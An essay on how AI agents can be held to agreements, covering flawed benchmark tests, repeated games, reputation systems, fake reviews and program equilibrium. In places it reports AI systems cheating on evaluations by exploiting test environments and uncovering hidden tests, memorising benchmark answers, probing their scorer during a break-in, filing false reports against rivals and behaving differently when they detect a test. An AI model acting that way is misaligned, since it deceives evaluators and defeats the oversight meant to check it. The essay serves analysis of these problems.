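SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI coding ability, shows how difficult this is. In each problem, a model must fix a real issue in open-source software, and it succeeds only if its code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the audited problems.

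In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one case, the tests looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single issue, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. If a contract used tests like these, an agent could do everything the written terms required and still lose its bonus.

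The auditors chose problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve, so flawed tests are probably overrepresented. Still, 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If careful work failed a contract's tests 16% of the time, the tests would have to catch careless work more than 83% of the time for a bonus of 1.5 to outweigh a cost of 1.

These flaws also remained even though three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the benchmark. Three reviewers would rarely all miss the same flaw by chance, so some of these flaws were probably easy for any reviewer to miss. Two parties drafting a test for a single job would probably check it less thoroughly.

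OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests reject correct work and others because their tests accept incomplete work. The second flaw lowers q and is hard to measure, since human reviewers found it to be the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review process using AI agents found it in 4.1%.

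Showing the agent the tests in advance would make it less likely to fail because of an unstated requirement. But an agent that knows the tests can also write code that passes them and does little else. Disclosure therefore lowers both e and q, and helps deterrence only if e falls by more than q.

Hidden tests can also reward prior knowledge of what they check. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems and solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning showed that it remembered a detail the tests required but the description omitted. Under a contract with the same tests, an agent that already knew what they required would earn a bonus that an equally skilled agent would lose if it knew only the contract.

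### Agents that act on the scorer

An agent can also search for information about the tests while it works. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its tests use more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

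METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Some of the model's attempts uncovered information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

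| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. In a contract, each row corresponds to a different way of deciding who gets paid. If the company checks only whether the tests pass, a successful cheat earns the full bonus, as in the last row. Treating cheating as failure requires someone to define, detect and prove it. Canceling every job where the judge suspects cheating would leave the parties with no verdict on some of the most important work, just as METR lost its data for several of its longest tasks.

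METR also had advantages that a trading partner may lack, including access to the model's raw reasoning. Its independence was limited, however, because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A judge that depends on one party for its evidence may have similar trouble convincing the other party that its verdict is fair.

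Cheating can extend beyond the assigned task. In August 2026, METR reported that the AI agents involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be driven mainly by learning how their scorer worked. Such an agent might put effort into studying the judge even when honest work would earn the same payment.

A judge might look for such behavior in an agent's reasoning, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. Hardware attestation could help establish which software an agent was running, but not whether its work was good.

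A decline in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The judge in a contract has the same difficulty estimating q. If it finds few breaches, the agents may be keeping their promises or hiding breaches better, and it cannot tell which from its own verdicts.

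A company may see that an agent's code is muddled even when no judge can confirm it. The company can't collect a fine on that basis, but it can stop hiring the agent.

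## Repeated dealings and reputation compared with enforced contracts

The threat to stop hiring an agent needs no judge, but it works only if the agent would lose more in future business than it saves by working carelessly.

### How much future business is enough

*CoopEval*, the benchmark that compares ways to sustain cooperation among language models, uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

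| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single game, defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other does. Suppose instead that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two agents play again. Each follows a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. If both keep to it, each expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

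2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Put another way, defecting gains the agent 1 once and costs it 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 when δ = 1/2 and 4 when δ = 0.8.

Once each agent expects the other to defect, carrying out this threat is in its own interest, because cooperating would yield 0 instead of 1. But both agents would do better by resuming cooperation than by defecting forever, and an agent that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to defect. Permanent retaliation also means that a single misread move ends cooperation for good. Shorter retaliation can be enough to deter defection. At δ = 0.8, three rounds of it reduce a defector's payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average, more than the 1 it gained by defecting.

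The same reasoning gives a minimum price for the billing agent. If careless work saves it 1 and it expects four more jobs, it must earn a profit of at least 0.25 on each job it does carefully. If the company notices careless work only half the time, the profit must be at least 0.5. Klein and Leffler's account of market forces depends on this premium, which a supplier risks losing if it does careless work. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the supplier no longer has this incentive to be careful.

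Cooperation also requires that the agents cannot foresee the last round. If both know that round 10 is the last, neither has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents often know when a job will end. In the supply contracts that Sajja and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol typically broke the deal by withholding the final payment.

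More capable agents may also find ways to gain more from cheating once. If the billing agent could gain 100 by selling the company's customer records, it would have to expect more than 400 further jobs, at a profit of 0.25 each, for honesty to be more profitable.

### Four ways to cooperate, six models

The researchers behind *CoopEval* tested whether language models cooperate when theory says they can. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used three other games:

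- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

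The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted each model to maximize its own points. In nearly all conditions, they ran every combination of models three times, including models with copies of themselves.

The games were then changed in four ways, including repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players met again with a stated 80% chance of another round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent history.

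Under mediation, a player could let a program choose its move. Suppose the program cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. Under contracts, players could agree to payments that depended on their moves. If a cooperator receives 2 from the other player, cooperating yields 1 more than defecting, whatever the other does.

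The models wrote the mediators and contracts and voted on which proposal to use. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it, and the game made the transfers automatically.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | What holds players to it | Average payoff | After simulated selection |
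|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | The same partner's later moves | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | Later partners | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | Later partners | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | A program that makes the move | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | The game, which moves the points | 0.801 | 0.999 |

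To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, they raised the share of models that scored well against the current mix, as if users were switching to the more profitable ones. Without a mechanism, selection made outcomes slightly worse because it drove out the few cooperators. With repetition, selection removed most of the defection, and contracts' lead over repetition shrank from 0.214 to 0.007.

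Once the population had adapted, an enforced contract therefore offered almost nothing beyond what a continuing relationship did. Repeated dealings also do not require anyone to collect payment from an unwilling player, which is the part of a contract that is hardest to provide outside a simulation.

The average also hides large differences between games. These scores put the benchmark's results for each game on the same scale, before selection.

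| Game | Repetition | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Repetition nearly matched contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and beat them in the trust game, where most models' contract proposals made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. It worked poorly in the other two games, in which GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. In the public goods game, a player can punish a defector only by withholding its own contribution, so the punishment also hurts the third player.

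Selection favored models that earned high payoffs when playing one another. In the repeated public goods game against the final population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.499, close to the 1.5 that full cooperation yields, and GPT-5.2 earned 1.290.

The result comes from selection among only six existing models, none of which was trained to exploit cooperators. The stated chance of another round ranged only from 70% to 90%, so the experiment did not test whether models stop cooperating below the theoretical threshold of 50%. Repeated play needed no enforcer to collect fines, but it still relied on the environment to give every player a fixed identity and a true record of earlier moves.

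### Universal defection remains possible

Repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium but does not rule out constant defection. If both agents always defect, whatever has happened before, an agent that cooperates once gets 0 instead of 1 and does not change later play, so constant defection is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under CoopEval's contracts, which both players must sign. If each expects the other to refuse, neither gains anything by signing. The two-agent version of the formal-contracts theorem rules out universal defection because one agent proposes a contract and the other's answer alone decides whether it takes effect, so the second agent has no reason to refuse a profitable offer.

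Agents in a continuing relationship therefore need some reason at the start to expect each other to cooperate. The models in CoopEval often had one, perhaps because the prisoner's dilemma and its well-known strategies are common in their training data. Two systems that are unfamiliar with each other might not have such a reason when negotiating an unfamiliar deal.

### Reputation among strangers

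Most agents on an open network will not meet the same partner often enough for repetition to sustain cooperation. With reputation, an agent that cheats one partner also loses business with others. In theory, reputation can sustain cooperation as well as repetition does, but in CoopEval it raised the score to only 0.321, or 0.227 when players saw more of the record.

The extra information should have helped agents tell cheating from punishment. An agent that defected last round may have cheated an honest partner or punished a cheater, and only the partner's own history can show which. A strategy called standing uses this history. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by failing to cooperate when all its partners are good. Agents cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Without the longer record, an agent may mistake punishment for cheating, so agents that punish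 cheaters risk being punished themselves.

The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record did little to help an agent. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other player in 58% of their written reasoning under reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, with only the partner's own record shown, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, whereas the theory predicts that the score should rise.

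### Medieval traders

Reputation may have worked better among people, though historians dispute the best-known case. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean, relied on agents abroad to sell their goods. Their letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's store of discarded documents. In papers from 1989 on, the economic historian Avner Greif argued from these letters that an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of all the others. In *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (2008), the economist Peter Klein summarizes Greif's account as saying that close ties, repeated dealings and careful record-keeping produced "order without law".

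Greif argued that even merchants whom an agent had never cheated had reason to join the boycott, because an agent whom others refuse to hire has less to lose and must be paid more to stay honest. In the billing example, an agent that expects four more jobs needs a profit of 0.25 on each, while one that expects a single further job needs a profit of 1.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They found that none of the examples offered as evidence shows a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders had a network of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement. Greif had already answered an earlier version of their argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), using quantitative and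 documentary evidence to argue that the law played only a marginal role in long-distance trade.

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders could turn to a court when reputation failed, so their success is weaker evidence about agents that have no court. Even on Greif's account, the traders belonged to a community in which a cheater could not easily take on a new identity.

Reputation can also work through an official who keeps the records. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the law merchant, a system of private judges at medieval trade fairs. Traders in the model rarely meet the same partner twice, but each can pay the judge to find out whether a partner owes money on an earlier judgment. The judge cannot seize property, but a trader who has cheated pays the damages because others will refuse to deal with them while the debt stands.

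The judge keeps the records and rules on disputes, and the traders impose the penalty. The judge needs far less power than a state court has, but could still sell false records. Only the loss of future fees discourages this, so the judge, like the traders, has reason to stay honest only while future income is worth more than the gain from cheating. Edwards and Ogilvie also disputed this case in a 2012 paper on the Champagne fairs that gives most of the credit to the region's rulers and their officials.

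### Starting again under a new name

An online agent can drop a bad record by changing its name, a practice known as whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that when new names are easy to get, cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players before anyone trusts them.

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, a newcomer must cooperate in its first round while its established partner defects, so the newcomer gets 0 instead of 2. An established agent that cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, which happens with probability 0.8. The expected loss of 1.6 is larger than the gain, so cheating leaves the agent worse off. But every honest newcomer also loses 2, and the pair together get 3 points in the newcomer's first round instead of 4.

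Players can sustain cooperation by distrusting newcomers until they earn trust. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this in a large population of randomly matched players who have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. More cooperation is lost as the share of newcomers grows. The loss could be large among AI agents, because an owner may create an agent for a single task and delete it before it has earned any trust.

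They also considered charging for names. In the example, a fee of 1.25 would be enough, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. However, a fee keeps out honest players who expect to gain little. Another option is to give each player one free name that it cannot replace, but then somebody has to check that no player collects two.

The models in CoopEval treated partners with no history better than partners that had just cooperated, which seems to be the opposite of making newcomers earn good treatment. If deployed agents behaved this way, an agent would gain by changing its name. But players lacked a history only in the opening round, when everyone was new, so the models may have just started out friendlier.

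*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good reputation attracts more business, which gives it more to steal. The agent can either keep working honestly or take part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor record.

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money a week, keeps $50 in fees, and has a 99% chance of continuing each week. If stealing the $1,000 ended its career, it would lose about $4,950 in expected fees, so it would stay honest. If it could rebuild its reputation under a new name in ten weeks, it would lose only about $470 and would gain by stealing. Rebuilding would have to take at least 23 weeks to deter it. Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats, which strengthens deterrence but makes honest work more expensive.

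### Who is the agent?

A record can stop matching the agent it describes even when the agent keeps its name. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an owner can copy a model and run many instances at once, and that an agent may have no memory between sessions. An agent without memory cannot retaliate against a partner that cheated it in an earlier session unless its owner keeps the record.

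Copying can weaken or strengthen reputation, depending on whether partners know which copies share an owner. If an owner runs 1,000 copies under separate names, a boycott of one leaves the other 999 in business. If partners know that all the copies belong to the same owner, one betrayal can lead them to boycott all 1,000. An owner who wanted to cheat would then do best to have every copy defect at once. This multiplies both the gain and the loss by 1,000, so the condition for cooperation is the same as for a single agent.

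An agent's record may also describe software it no longer runs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists model swapping, in which an agent runs an altered model under an established name, among the threats to agent identity. The agent's owner may also deny responsibility for what it did. Even an unchanged model can act differently when given new instructions, and Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs. A credential can therefore show a partner which agent it is dealing with, but not how that agent will behave.

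Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A partner that sees only a shared key cannot tell which agent cheated it.

### Records that anyone can write

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents and publishing feedback about them on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Identities and reviews are both cheap to create under this standard. It went live in January 2026 on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for running programs. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to May 13 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

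| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

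The registry does not let an agent's owner rate it, but an owner can open other accounts and rate it from those. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. At the median cost, 1,000 favorable reviews would come to $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base. Xiong and colleagues also found that reviews were rarely tied to a transaction that anyone could check. They flagged reviewers based on patterns of behavior, so some of those flagged may be genuine. The market was also only a few months old, and a reputation record may attract more fake reviews than honest ones when little money depends on it.

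The identities are transferable tokens, so an owner could build up an agent's reputation and then sell the identity to someone who plans to exploit it. Fake reviews can also damage competitors. Agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations similarly filed false reports to remove their rivals.

One response is to limit what an agent can gain from a false reputation. In *AgentValve* (2026), trust passes through a network of agents, each of which caps how much it extends to others. If honest agents together extend at most $100 of credit to a group, the group cannot raise that limit by inventing 1,000 more members. The cap limits the damage even if no one identifies the cheater, but it also denies credit to a genuine newcomer that no honest agent vouches for.

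*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead recommends tying every agent to a verified human owner. Reviews from agents with the same owner would then carry little weight. Online services similarly stop people from opening many accounts by checking identity documents, or phone and credit card numbers that are hard to get in bulk. Verifying owners would also prevent whitewashing, because an owner's record would carry over from one agent to the next.

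The agents would then have to trust whoever verifies the owners. A verifier could sell a cheater a second identity, or attach another agent's bad record to an honest owner, who would lose business with every partner that consults the register.

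## Agents that show each other their code

Even an honest record of an agent's past is only indirect evidence of what it will do next. The agent's program determines what it will do, so a partner that could read the program would need the record less. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by being the only one to switch programs.

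### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined users who each give a program to the same computer. The computer can run a program as a set of instructions, and it can also compare the program, as a text file, with another one. Suppose two users play the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, and both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

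The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each user gets −1. A user who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets −2 at best. Neither user gains by switching, so they can cooperate without a fine, judge or second meeting. Unlike a move in the ordinary game, a change to one program changes what the other does.

The equilibrium is fragile because the program compares the two programs' texts, not their behavior. An extra space or a renamed variable makes both programs defect. Two companies whose programmers had the same idea independently would get −2 each, as would two that agreed on a text if one later fixed a typo in its copy. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, because no program can do better than −2 against one that always defects.

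### Programs that search for proofs

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that prove statements about each other instead of comparing texts. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later described a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every proof up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The wording of the other program's text doesn't matter. No program can exploit DupocBot, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

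The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot plays a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each one's choice depends on the other's. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.

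1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for DupocBot to find.
2. DupocBot then finds it and cooperates, so P is true.
3. The proof system can follow this reasoning about DupocBot's code, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

This works as long as the length limit is large enough. The same reasoning leads to a bad result for CupodBot, a seemingly more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot find proofs of each other's defection, so both defect.

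*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

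| | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against DupocBot | Against CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| **CupodBot** | Both cooperate | Both defect | CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot defects | Both defect |

Duclaux and colleagues worked out these results by reasoning about the programs, because searching every proof up to a useful length would take too much computation. They checked their reasoning with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. Some pairings remain undecided. If one program cooperates only because its proof search failed, the other may need a proof of that failure, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

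Ordinary programs are even harder to analyze. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which entrants' programs received each other's source code, but analyzing it worked so badly that the top three ignored it and played randomly.

### Programs that run each other

A program can also run its opponent to see what the opponent will do. If both programs do this, each run starts another and neither reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this with a program that, with a small probability ε, cooperates without running a simulation. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

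When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that cooperates outright. Every earlier run copies that move, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 0.05, each decision takes 20 runs on average. An agent that always defects against this program averages −1.9 (0 in 5% of games and −2 in the rest), compared with −1 for cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

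These programs are much less fragile than the one that looks for an exact copy. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld showed that the simulating program and programs that search for proofs cooperate with each other, so two companies wouldn't need to choose the same method.

Larger groups are harder because the number of simulations can grow without limit. With three players, each run simulates two others with probability 0.95, so it starts 1.9 new runs on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) showed in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulating programs can support a much wider range of agreements if they share a source of random numbers. Without one, they cannot support every agreement that programs that compare each other's text can. Agents without a trusted third party would have to produce the shared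 random numbers themselves.

Simulation also assumes that a program cannot tell a simulated game from a real one. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, getting 0 while its partner got −3.

### Which agreements can conditional commitments support?

Tennenholtz extended his result beyond the prisoner's dilemma. His general program plays its part in an agreed outcome if everyone has submitted the same text. If one player's text differs, the program holds that player to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. This supports any outcome that players can reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least that lowest payoff.

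*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a fuller version for two players who can use commitment devices, such as programs, lawyers with irrevocable instructions and printed price guarantees. Informally, for any two-player game with finitely many moves, some set of devices can support every outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. This includes outcomes where the players choose their moves by a joint lottery. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always play the original game without one.

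In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce chooses between a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, and a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, so both can hire one and cooperate.

Conditional promises can also contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the move that the other device produces. The rules must then give a definite price for every possible pair of advertisements.

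The theorem covers bad deals as well as good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, two devices could commit one player to cooperating always and the other to cooperating half the time. The first player gets −2 on average and the second gets −0.5. The first would also get −2 if it refused, so this is an equilibrium. In the formal-contracts theorem, one agent proposes a contract and keeps the surplus, which rules out such waste. Kalai and colleagues note that having so many equilibria makes coordination difficult, though talking beforehand can help the players settle on one.

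### Language models as authors and readers

Language models can write and interpret programs, which makes these ideas easier to test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models predict behavior from code. They gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

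OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names from the code. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its score to 84%. When told to reason step by step, the ten models not designed for reasoning scored between 66% and 84% on the code with meaningless names. Programs that made random choices were harder for the models to predict.

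The researchers then had Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs for two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model each wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other and could read each other's code. Each copy could also study the other's program from the previous stage. The researchers told some copies only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

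The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, but did not substantially outperform them. The agents told to avoid deception lost some points to the others and took countermeasures. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types, much as *CoopEval* did among models. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

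Disclosure may not explain much of this cooperation. The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first stage and much less later, when they responded to past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs no access to code. The main experiments also never hid the code, so they can't show how much disclosure added. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies did not converge on cooperation.

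Glass wrote strategies as short plain-language documents instead of code. In his game, one player reads another's strategy, then either splits an endowment with that player or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided which choice the first player's strategy implied. Among nine strategies, the best was to share only with players that would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last.

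Two copies of the winning strategy could both share or both take without contradiction, since each does whatever the other would do. Löb's theorem resolves this kind of circularity for DupocBot, and the small chance of cooperating outright resolves it for Oesterheld's program. In Glass's tournament, the judge model decided that they would share. A strategy lost a lot by being misread, because receiving a share was worth about five times what a strategy lost by giving one. Glass also chose the nine strategies, and a different mix could have changed the ranking.

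### What the game still enforces

In all of these games, the program that a player shows is the one that acts. Suppose instead that an agent could show the program that cooperates with its exact copy and then run one that always defects. Its partner would cooperate, and the agent would get 0 instead of −1. If both agents can do this, both defect and get −2, so disclosed code is cheap talk unless something makes the agent run the code it showed.

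Tennenholtz points out that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their choices. In his example, the users decide whether to open their disk space to each other, and a shared computer could open it itself. But if a program's output is "write careful code for the billing system", something else still has to write the code.

Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body would have to build commitment devices or whether the players could create them themselves. In their example of competing shops, they suggest that the newspaper or another legal entity check that the advertisements lead to definite prices. Customers would still need some way to hold each shop to its advertised price.

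Program equilibrium reduces what the enforcer has to do. Nobody has to prove a breach or collect a fine, because the partner's program responds to the disclosed code by defecting. This works even against a judgment-proof agent, because an agent with no money can still lose the benefits of cooperation. The enforcer only has to guarantee that the disclosed program is the one running and that its owner can't replace it. Special hardware can verify which software is running, and a blockchain can hold a program that nobody can alter.

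Preventing owners from replacing their programs matters most when punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher. A program punishes because its code requires it to, but its owner would rather switch to a gentler program once the other side has deviated. If the other side expects this switch, the threat of punishment won't deter it from deviating.

### Reading a neural network

DupocBot fits in a few lines of code, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, learned in training. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Two companies could exchange their models' weights and still not know what either model would do.

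A partner that can't prove how an agent will behave might still predict it. Suppose the partner predicts the agent's move correctly with probability a, then makes the predicted move itself. An agent that cooperates gets −1 if the prediction is right and −3 if it is wrong, an average of 2a − 3. An agent that defects gets −2 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, an average of −2a. Cooperating is therefore better if a exceeds 3/4. The best models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test were more accurate than this, but the test used short programs that nobody had written to mislead them. A more capable agent could write a program that looks cooperative but defects under a condition the partner overlooks.

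Simulation is the most practical reply because it requires only the ability to run a network, not an explanation of how it works. It has two weaknesses. If the owner keeps the weights and lets the partner query the model, the owner could answer with a different model. The agent may also recognize the test. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters bad behavior only if an agent can't tell the test from the real interaction, and compare this to the concern that AI systems notice when they are being evaluated. Months of realistic dealings would be much harder to fake than a single move in the prisoner's dilemma.

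Another reply is interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent. Duclaux and colleagues expect it to help agents reason about each other's behavior, but they have not tested this with neural networks.

Owners could also have a language model write a short, readable program that acts in its place, as Kimi-K2 did. This suits decisions with a few possible moves, such as whether to release a payment. A program that builds a software feature would need to call the language model again, so its behavior would depend on the model's weights.

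### What disclosure gives away

A disclosed program can show a partner how to exploit it. In Duclaux and colleagues' set of eight programs, three defect against the one that always cooperates. Disclosure can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. If a purchasing agent's code contains the highest price it will pay, a seller that reads the code can ask for exactly that price. In CT-Bench, GPT-4.1 bargained better when it knew more about its partner.

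Owners have other secrets to protect, such as customers' data in an agent's instructions. Weights are especially risky to share, because a partner could copy the model or search it privately for inputs that make it misbehave. The risk is worse if only one side discloses, since the other can exploit what it learns without exposing itself.

Partial disclosure might protect some of these secrets. Duclaux and colleagues gave their eight programs a signal that narrowed down which program they faced, and measured how much of the uncertainty it removed. In one version, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they faced a program they would cooperate with. When signals reflected how programs behave, removing 47% of the uncertainty left mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs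 that required certainty needed full disclosure.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), agents learn only how similar they are to each other. This could reveal much less than sharing their code would, but somebody must calculate the similarity honestly.

The thresholds in Duclaux and colleagues' experiment come from a set of eight programs, each of which knows the other seven. A stranger's agent could run any program, so a hint about its identity would remove much less uncertainty. They also proved, more generally, that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. An agent that shows its negotiating code but hides how it decides whether to deliver gives its partner no assurance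 about delivery.

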